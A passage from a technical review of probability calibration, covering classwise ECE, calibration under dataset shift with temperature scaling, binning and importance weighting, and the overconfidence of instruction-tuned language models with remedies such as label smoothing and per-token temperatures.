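| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.0091 → 0.0045 | 0.0071 → 0.0051 | 0.0043 → 0.0048 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.0066 → 0.0066 | 0.0044 → 0.0041 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0022 → 0.0016 | 0.0021 → 0.0017 | 0.0016 → 0.0016 |
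| 20 Newsgroups, text network | 0.0195 → 0.0083 | 0.0093 → 0.0091 | 0.0131 → 0.0105 |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 0.0581 → 0.0376 | 0.0399 → 0.0320 | 0.0635 → 0.0281 |

These numbers look small because most classes have a probability near zero on most images. If a network assigned probability 1 to every prediction, its average classwise ECE would be twice its error rate divided by the number of classes. With 100 classes and an error rate of 23 per cent, that is only 0.0046. The averages can hide a large error on one class. The CIFAR results also do not cover rare classes, because every class in those datasets is equally common.

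Label smoothing and focal loss each had a lower classwise ECE than log loss on 10 of the 11 network-dataset pairs before temperature scaling. After scaling, label smoothing was better than log loss on two pairs and worse on nine. Focal loss was better on seven, equal on one and worse on three, and most of these differences were below 0.001.

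## Calibration on datasets other than the one used for fitting

In most of the tests described so far, the calibration and test data came from the same source. In use, a classifier is often applied to data from elsewhere, such as X-rays from another hospital's scanners or photographs taken in worse light. Researchers call this difference dataset shift, and it can make a correction fitted to the original data wrong for the new data.

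### What a fitted correction records

A fitted temperature or bin rate reflects how confidence related to accuracy on one dataset. Suppose a two-class network makes a group of predictions on the calibration set with a raw confidence of 0.99, and 90 per cent of them are right. Temperature scaling fits T = 2.09, which lowers the confidence to 0.90. Histogram binning stores a rate of 0.90 for the bin that contains 0.99.

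On new data, the network still gives a similar group of predictions a raw confidence of 0.99, but only 70 per cent of them are right. Both corrections still return 0.90, which is now 0.20 too high. Correcting this would require a temperature of 5.42 or a bin rate of 0.70, but finding either value requires some information about the new data.

The old correction still helps in this example, because the uncorrected confidence would be 0.29 too high. It can make calibration worse if the network was underconfident at first. Suppose the raw confidence is 0.80 and the accuracy on the calibration set is 0.90. The fitted temperature is 0.63, which raises the confidence to 0.90. If accuracy falls to 0.70 on new data, the corrected confidence is 0.20 too high, while the uncorrected confidence is 0.10 too high.

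A fall in accuracy would not affect calibration if confidence fell by the same amount. Usually it falls by less.

### Changed inputs and changed class frequencies

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes two common assumptions about how data change. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the class probabilities for each input stay the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

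Covariate shift can produce the fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70. Suppose the group of predictions includes sharp photographs, which the network always classifies correctly, and blurred ones, which it classifies correctly 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy is 0.90 if three quarters of the calibration photographs are sharp, and falls to 0.70 if only a quarter of the new ones are. The chance of a correct answer on any given photograph does not change.

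Label shift can have a similar effect. Suppose an engineer calibrates a diagnostic classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and it gives some patients a 0.90 probability of being sick. A clinic then uses it in a population where only 20 per cent are sick. Sick people are now 0.4 times as common as in the calibration set, and healthy people 1.6 times as common. The correct probability becomes

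(0.4 × 0.90) / (0.4 × 0.90 + 1.6 × 0.10) = 0.69.

In a two-class task, label shift adds the same constant to the log-odds of every case, here ln(0.4/1.6), or −1.39. As with the class-weighted tabular models, Platt scaling can correct this error but a new temperature cannot.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a task in which one class grew from 50 per cent of cases in the old data to 80 per cent in the new data. Even a classifier that returned the exact probabilities for the old data was miscalibrated on the new data. About 80 per cent of the cases to which it gave a probability of 0.5 belonged to the growing class. Histogram binning fitted on the old data was miscalibrated in the same way.

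### The benchmark of 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods under dataset shift. They compared temperature scaling with several alternatives, including ensembles that average the probabilities of ten networks, each trained from different random starting weights.

For images, they used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring or adding noise, each at five levels of severity. For advertising, they used 37 million records from the company Criteo to predict whether someone would click on an ad. They simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset.

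| Data | ECE | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling still improved on the uncorrected network, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortion became more severe. Ensembles were better calibrated under strong distortion. This was not due to their size alone, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

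On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse and raised the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391, while the ensemble lowered it to 0.366. The fitted temperature may have been below 1, as in the underconfident example above, since a temperature above 1 would normally reduce the overconfidence that shift causes. The ensemble's ECE was no better than the uncorrected network's, but the calibration part of its Brier score was lower than the other methods' at most levels of shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that this part largely explained how the methods ranked.

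In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network on ten of the topics in 20 Newsgroups and tested it on articles about the other ten. None of the network's possible answers could be right, so it should have been very uncertain. Temperature scaling did not appear to increase its uncertainty much on these articles, and only the ensembles were consistently more uncertain about them than about articles on the training topics.

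### Newer image models

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the image models of that time were well calibrated under distribution shift too, with Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer among the best. Hekler and colleagues later tested the underconfident models ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA alongside older models. They fitted the corrections on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on images with 19 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity.

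The ECE of the older models rose with severity, but the uncorrected ECE of the newer ones fell. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and distortion narrowed the gap by reducing their accuracy more than their confidence. Temperature scaling had already closed that gap on ordinary photographs, so the fall in accuracy made the corrected models overconfident. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and by 0.034 at the fifth.

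Hekler and colleagues saw a similar pattern on two sets of undistorted photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs collected later with ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Corrections improved the calibration of ResNet and ViT on both sets but worsened that of EVA on both. They greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Even so, the corrected newer models had a lower ECE than the corrected older ones under severe shift.

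The newer models lost this advantage after fine-tuning on photographs of skin lesions. Distorting those photographs raised the ECE of every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the newer models resisted shift on ImageNet because of their training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

*TrustMix* (2026) introduces a correction designed for shifted data and tests it on the most severe distortions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The networks include a ResNet-152 and a ViT, and all the corrections compared use only undistorted calibration data. TrustMix had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, on every dataset and network, but other corrections sometimes had lower log loss.

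### Training losses under real-world shifts

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes in data that occur when classifiers are used in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues studied eight tasks, which included classifying tissue slides from new hospitals, wildlife photographs from new locations, and drawings of objects that appeared only as photographs in the training data.

They compared log loss with label smoothing, focal loss and entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for spreading probability across the classes. Without any correction after training, the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE on the shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. On two of the photograph tasks, its ECE was half that of log loss. Neither method worked as consistently alone, and the combination often worsened calibration on data from the original source.

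After correction, no training loss consistently beat log loss, so Roschewitz and colleagues advise against changing the loss to improve calibration when a correction will follow. This finding agrees with the mixed results for focal loss on unshifted data and the poor results for label smoothing.

### BERT and RoBERTa on new text

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found a clearer benefit from label smoothing. They fine-tuned two pretrained language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks and tested each on data from the original source and from a new one:

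- SNLI and MNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI covers a wider range of writing.
- Quora and Twitter supply pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing.
- SWAG and HellaSWAG ask for the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage. HellaSWAG exploits statistical biases in pretrained models.

The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling. Desai and Durrett fitted every temperature on the original source. For label smoothing, they spread α = 0.1 over the wrong classes only.

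| Network and test data | Log loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI (original) | 0.0254 → 0.0114 | 0.0712 → 0.0837 |
| BERT, MNLI (new) | 0.0703 → 0.0361 | 0.0374 → 0.0405 |
| BERT, Quora (original) | 0.0271 → 0.0097 | 0.0633 → 0.0816 |
| BERT, Twitter (new) | 0.0851 → 0.0715 | 0.0630 → 0.0578 |
| BERT, SWAG (original) | 0.0249 → 0.0085 | 0.1001 → 0.1089 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG (new) | 0.1262 → 0.1283 | 0.0573 → 0.0534 |
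| RoBERTa, SNLI (original) | 0.0193 → 0.0084 | 0.0638 → 0.0870 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI (new) | 0.0362 → 0.0146 | 0.0450 → 0.0593 |
| RoBERTa, Quora (original) | 0.0233 → 0.0088 | 0.0611 → 0.0869 |
| RoBERTa, Twitter (new) | 0.0955 → 0.0786 | 0.0891 → 0.0531 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG (original) | 0.0176 → 0.0076 | 0.0881 → 0.1140 |
| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG (new) | 0.1193 → 0.1122 | 0.0214 → 0.0223 |

Log loss followed by temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on all the datasets used for fitting. Among the other datasets, label smoothing did better on Twitter and HellaSWAG, with or without scaling, but log loss with scaling had the lowest ECE on MNLI for both networks.

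Differences in the best temperature for each dataset explain much of this. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so the temperature fitted on SNLI was nearly right for MNLI. The best temperature was 1.39 on Quora but 2.79 on Twitter, and 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG. The size of the fall in accuracy did not predict how much the temperature had to change. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points from SNLI to MNLI and by only 4 from Quora to Twitter.

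Label smoothing probably helped for the same reason that underconfidence helped EVA. Networks trained with it were less confident than those trained with log loss, which harmed calibration on the original data but partly offset overconfidence on new data. On HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa's accuracy was 42 per cent compared with 82 per cent on SWAG, the reduction in confidence from label smoothing nearly cancelled the overconfidence.

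The scaled results for label smoothing deserve some caution because temperature scaling raised the ECE on every original source, by 0.009 to 0.026. Such an increase is unusual for a correction fitted on data from the same source.

### Detecting unfamiliar images with focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well networks trained with focal loss detect unfamiliar images, but not how well calibrated they are on those images. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and on CIFAR-10 images with severe added noise. Their score is the percentage chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a prediction with higher entropy than a random ordinary CIFAR-10 image, so 50 is no better than guessing.

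| Network and unfamiliar images | Log loss | Log loss, scaled | Label smoothing | Focal loss (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, SVHN | 61.7 | 59.7 | 68.7 | 96.7 |
| Wide-ResNet, SVHN | 96.8 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-110, noisy images | 77.5 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 82.3 |
| Wide-ResNet, noisy images | 81.1 | 80.7 | 71.1 | 82.2 |

Focal loss scored higher than log loss in all four tests, but the advantage was large only for the ResNet-110 on SVHN. Temperature scaling changed the scores very little.

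A high score does not mean that the confidences are right. A network that gives ordinary images a confidence of 0.99 and noisy ones 0.90 could separate them perfectly but be badly overconfident on the noisy images if it classified only half of them correctly. On SVHN, every prediction is wrong, so only a confidence of zero would match the accuracy, and calibration in the usual sense is impossible.

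### Isotonic regression and binning under shift

Flexible corrections can fit the calibration data more closely, so their calibration can worsen more when the data change. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but its advantage shrank as distortion grew. At the highest severity, temperature scaling was better for ViT.

*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared the two methods under four conditions, labelled C1 to C4, within one dataset. The table gives the change in the Brier score (a negative number is an improvement) and the calibration slope. Like the coefficient in Cox's test, the slope should be 1, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme.

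| Condition | Brier change, temperature scaling | Brier change, isotonic regression | Slope, temperature scaling | Slope, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling did better under every condition. Isotonic regression helped in only one of the four, which an average would have hidden. Isotonic regression often produces probabilities close to 0 or 1, and their extreme log-odds may partly explain the very low slopes. Virdee gives no confidence intervals for these figures and makes no claim about other datasets, so the study adds only modest support for temperature scaling.

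There is less evidence on histogram binning beyond the label-shift simulation described above. Its distribution-free guarantee doesn't cover shifted data, because it requires the calibration and test examples to come from the same distribution.

### Refitting on labels from the new data

The most direct remedy is to refit the correction on labelled examples from the new source. Temperature scaling needs few of them. In the first worked example, the true accuracy is 0.70 and the old correction is wrong by 0.20. With 100 new labels, the observed accuracy would be between 0.61 and 0.79 in about 95 per cent of samples, and in those samples the refitted confidence would be within 0.09 of the true accuracy.

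Refitting the temperature on another dataset can change a model's confidence considerably. Desai and Durrett's temperatures for RoBERTa are 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. If RoBERTa gave one of four answers a confidence of 0.90 at the SWAG temperature, with the other three equally likely, that confidence would fall to 0.55 at the HellaSWAG temperature.

The new labels have to come from the data the classifier will be used on, and a later shift in that data can make the refitted temperature wrong again.

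### Importance weighting

If labels for the new data are too expensive, unlabelled examples can help. Importance weighting gives more weight to the old calibration examples that resemble the new data. For covariate shift, the weight of an input is its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old. Gupta and colleagues replace the share of positives in each bin with

Σ w(x)y / Σ w(x),

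where w(x) is the weight of input x, y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and the sums run over the examples in the bin.

In the example with sharp and blurred photographs, sharp ones fall from 75 to 25 per cent of the data, so each sharp photograph gets a weight of 1/3 and each blurred one a weight of 3. If correct predictions count as positives, the weighted rate of positives in 100 calibration examples is (75 × 1/3 + 15 × 3) / (75 × 1/3 + 25 × 3), or 0.70, which is the accuracy on the new data. Gupta and colleagues proved that if the weights are known and bounded, the weighted rates approach the true rates on the new data as the calibration set grows. In preliminary simulations, they estimated the weights from unlabelled data and achieved approximate calibration.

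The same weights can be used in the loss when fitting other corrections. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies them to isotonic regression and reports better calibration.

The weights are hard to estimate, especially for images, where no two inputs are the same. The method also requires the old data to contain examples of everything in the new data. If every calibration photograph is sharp, reweighting them cannot show how accurate the network is on blurred ones. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that importance weighting also performs poorly when some weights are very large, because the result then depends on a few examples. The error limit that Gupta and colleagues proved grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If the largest weight is 3 and the smallest is 1/3, the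 limit is 81 times as wide as without shift.

Label shift is easier to correct because the correction needs only one weight per class. Podkopaev and Ramdas multiply each class's rate in a bin by that class's weight, then divide by the sum of these products, as in the diagnostic example. The weights can be estimated from unlabelled data. Suppose that on the old data the classifier labels 90 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy people as sick. If it labels 26 per cent of the new population as sick, then 20 per cent must be sick, because 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

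In their simulation, binning with estimated weights was almost as well calibrated as binning with the true weights, and both were close to perfect. The method fails if the inputs within each class have also changed. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses similar weights to measure calibration error on unlabelled data and warns that they can be unreliable for classes with few examples.

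### Fitting on perturbed or unrelated images

An engineer who has no data from the new source can try to imitate the shift. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed fitting the correction on randomly altered copies of the calibration images. This needs no new labels, because a blurred image of a cat keeps the label "cat". If half the images in the first example were altered and accuracy on the altered half was 0.70, the fitted confidence would be 0.80, which is 0.10 too low for ordinary images and 0.10 too high for altered ones. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the method works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the shift that later occurs.

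Roschewitz and colleagues fitted the temperature on the ordinary calibration images together with unlabelled photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task. They gave each texture photograph a target that spread probability equally over all the classes. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well.

In the first worked example, adding textures in this proportion would raise T from 2.09 to 2.49 if the network gave them the same confidence as the other images. The corrected confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, which is closer to the accuracy of 0.70 on the new data but too low for the original data.

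The experiments showed the same trade-off. Classifiers with corrections fitted on textures were the best calibrated on shifted data in all eight tasks, even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures, but on several tasks they were worse calibrated on the original data. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shift, which computes a temperature for each input. A second method designed for shift, which uses an input's distance from familiar examples, helped considerably on mammograms but worsened some results on tissue slides and had little effect on many tasks.

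Roschewitz and colleagues also confirmed the benefit of ensembles, using three networks in each. Scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling the average gave better calibration on the original data in most tasks. Disagreement between the networks may explain the difference. In a two-class task, three networks with a confidence of 0.90 average 0.90 if they agree but only 0.63 if one predicts the other class. Networks are likely to disagree more often on unfamiliar data, so averaging lowers confidence where it is most likely to be too high. Adding textures often made the ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowered their confidence too far.

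## Language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. It is therefore a classifier with one class per token. Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000 classes.

Users usually care more about whether an answer is right than about the next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can apply the softmax to only the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D, which makes the model an ordinary four-class classifier. The usual test is MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects.

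Open-ended answers have no fixed list of classes, and different strings of tokens can mean the same thing. One solution is to sample many answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and use each group's share of the samples as its confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models are well calibrated in this sense, although they were trained only to predict tokens.

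A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "90 per cent" after an answer. That number is part of the text and need not match any probability from the softmax.

### Two uses of temperature

Temperature scaling fits T to labelled data. As Mattei and Loureiro point out, people more often set a language model's temperature by hand, to make its text more or less varied. The formula is the same in both cases. Changing T affects only a classifier's confidence, because the classifier always returns its top class, but it changes the text written by a language model that draws each token at random.

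Raising T can make whole texts more predictable even though it makes each token less predictable. Suppose a model starts with token X 90 per cent of the time and token Y 10 per cent. After X, 100 continuations are equally likely, while after Y there is only one. The entropy of the whole text is 4.47 nats at T = 1. At T = 2 the model chooses X 75 per cent of the time, and the entropy falls to 4.02 nats. Mattei and Loureiro found the same effect in a two-token example and left open how much it matters in real models.

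Adjusting the temperature also cannot give a user the proportions they ask for. If a model writes "heads" for 80 per cent of its simulated fair coin tosses and "tails" for the rest, T = 2 reduces the share of heads to 67 per cent. The two become equally likely only at infinite temperature, where every other token is just as likely too. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) instead fine-tunes models on outputs drawn at random from the desired distribution.

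### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath et al. (2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests if the prompt labelled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

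In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng compared open models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning. Their reliability diagrams show that tuning made the models overconfident, whichever dataset the developers had used. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how tuning changed calibration in six newer models. They tested the tuned versions with a plain prompt and with their usual chat format. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

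| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. In the chat format, the smaller Gemma model answered 42 per cent of the questions wrongly. Its ECE almost equals that error rate, as it would if the model were certain of every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these figures as scores over all four options, but they probably cover only the predicted answer, because the same model's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for a four-option score at its accuracy.

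Tuning can also raise a model's confidence on questions in languages missing from the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on translations of MMLU into 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not. On a harder test in 29 languages, however, tuning slightly lowered the ECE of Mistral-7B, from 0.150 to about 0.13.

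Researchers have proposed several causes of this overconfidence. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) traces it to tuning examples that the model already knows, which fits the mechanism described in the introduction. Huang, Lu and Zeng suggest that tuning makes the model's features less diverse, and they cite a theorem that links diverse features to better calibration on new data. RLHF may add to the problem, since Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that the reward models used to score responses often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also blames benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which makes guessing the better strategy.

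### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three pretrained models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at α = 0.1, which spreads a tenth of each target's probability over the whole vocabulary. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Tuning data | Model | No smoothing | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3, 8B | 0.113 | 0.073 |
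| Alpaca | Gemma 2, 2B | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Llama 3, 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Gemma 2, 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3, 8B | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2, 2B | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing also lowered the ECE in every comparison on HellaSwag and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. One pair of HellaSwag results has exactly the same numbers for Mistral and Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

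Label smoothing also improved calibration in other languages. On the 42-language test, tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma's ECE from 0.051 to 0.317 without smoothing, but with smoothing the ECE was 0.044. The gains were smaller on the 29-language test, where Llama 3.1's ECE fell only from 0.159 to 0.153.

Label smoothing can take a lot of memory because the loss depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a version that uses 1,164 megabytes.

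### Hidden size and vocabulary

Smoothing helped much less when Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned Llama models with one and three billion parameters. They argue that such models cannot become very confident in the first place. Their argument concerns the hidden size D, the number of features from which the last layer computes the logits. If each feature and the last layer's weights have a limited size, the overall size of the list of logits is at most

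R = ρ√D,

where ρ combines the two limits. One logit can then exceed all the others by about R at most. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the highest possible probability is roughly

1 / (1 + (V − 1) · exp(−R)).

If V is 256,000 and R is 10 for a hidden size of 2,048, no token can have a probability above 0.08. Doubling the hidden size with ρ fixed raises R to 14.1 and the limit to 0.84. A small hidden size or a large vocabulary therefore restricts confidence, which leaves little for label smoothing to correct because it only lowers confidence.

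This limit applies to the whole vocabulary, but researchers normally measure confidence on MMLU among only the four answer letters. If one letter's logit is 10 higher than each of the other three, its confidence among the four is 0.9999, even if its probability in the full vocabulary is only 0.08. The limit therefore hardly restricts overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. The smoothed target doesn't explain the improvement well either. With α = 0.1, each wrong letter gets a target of about 0.0000004, so the right letter's target among the four is still practically 1. Smoothing clearly helped in the experiments, but probably through its wider effect on the logits during training.

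The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 is also hard to explain. It became by far the most overconfident of the three models, even though its hidden size is only 2,304 and its vocabulary is the largest. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a built-in cap on its logits, but by their own formula, smaller logits should make high confidence harder to reach.

### Temperatures fitted on matched and shifted questions

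Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model on several tests. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* reports that temperatures transfer less reliably. Its four models had all been trained on human preferences, and the test combined MMLU with three other multiple-choice datasets. The researchers fitted the temperature on 1,000 questions from the same collection in the matched setting, and on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and responses, in the shifted setting. The table gives the ECE, with the uncorrected figures taken from the shifted comparison.

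| Model | Uncorrected | Matched temperature | Shifted temperature | Matched label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.050 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.190 |

A matched temperature worked well for all four models. A shifted temperature worked almost as well for OLMo, helped Mistral only a little and made the other two worse. The study's own training method, described earlier, did better than the shifted temperature on three models, but on matched questions ordinary temperature scaling did better than the training method on all four.

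Label smoothing made calibration much worse on open-ended questions. The researchers trained each model on trivia questions from PopQA and tested it on TriviaQA, measuring confidence by sampling answers and grouping those with the same meaning. The models' ECEs were between 0.05 and 0.14 without further training, and between 0.30 and 1.00 after training with label smoothing. An ECE of 1 means that the model gave the same wrong answer to a question every time it was sampled, so the training had damaged its accuracy as well as its calibration.

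Training with label smoothing on the matched multiple-choice questions also lowered the models' accuracy on five general benchmarks by about 14 percentage points. Huang, Lu and Zeng found no such drop, but they used smoothing while first tuning pretrained models on broad collections of instructions. The later study used it while further training finished models on narrow sets of questions, so the narrow training itself may have caused much of the drop.

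*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) recommends fitting a new temperature for every model and dataset, which takes only a small labelled set. Labels may not be necessary when the pretrained version of a model is available. *BaseCal* (2026) describes an earlier method that chooses the temperature so that the tuned model's probabilities match the pretrained model's, and it extends this use of the pretrained model to open-ended answers.

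### Predicting the temperature

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why a temperature fitted on ordinary text may not suit questions. Only a few tokens in a response carry the answer, so the fit depends mostly on the other tokens. If the model is well calibrated on connecting words but overconfident on facts, the best single temperature stays close to 1 and the model remains overconfident on facts.

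Adaptive temperature scaling adds a small network that reads the model's features and computes a separate temperature for each token. Training uses ordinary log loss when the model's top token is correct and a uniform target distribution when it is wrong, which pushes the temperature up. All the corrections were fitted on a version of Alpaca and tested on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the response.

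| Model and test | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Scaling-binning | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.296 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.544 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.320 | 0.254 |
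| Qwen-Chat 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.385 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.494 | 0.192 |

The single temperature helped in every row, though often only slightly. The per-token temperature had the lowest ECE of the four in every row and used no labels from the tests. Its advantage is less certain for the larger Llama model on TriviaQA, where the single temperature had the better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200).

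*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts one temperature, T, for a whole task. A small network turns the language model's features for each question into a number, and T is the average of these numbers over the task's questions. The network learns from labelled examples of other tasks and needs only unlabelled questions from the new one. Shen and colleagues held out each MMLU subject in turn and trained on the other 56. The table gives averages for Llama-2-Chat 7B.

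| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.191 |
| One temperature fitted on the other subjects | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject's own labels | 0.062 | 0.161 |

A temperature fitted on other subjects produced most of the improvement in the Brier score. This is consistent with the poor transfer from Alpaca, because the other subjects used the same multiple-choice format. Format may therefore matter more than subject when choosing data to fit the temperature.

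Thermometer did better than fitting T directly when fewer than about 30 labelled examples were available. A version trained on Llama-2-Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B models. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, Thermometer was not clearly better than a single temperature fitted on the other tasks. For open-ended answers, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its own response was correct and calibrated the probability of "Yes". On six new datasets, this reduced the ECE from 0.127 to 0.065, while a temperature fitted on other datasets gave 0.071.

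### Confidence stated in words

Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. Shen and colleagues found no such advantage for Llama-2-Chat 7B. On MMLU, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.315, compared with 0.260 for its uncorrected probabilities. On open-ended questions, the two ECEs were nearly equal.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models to state a percentage for each of the four options separately. In the chat format, the ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that stated 96 per cent for every option would have an ECE of 0.71. Pretrained models also did poorly, but better than their tuned versions.

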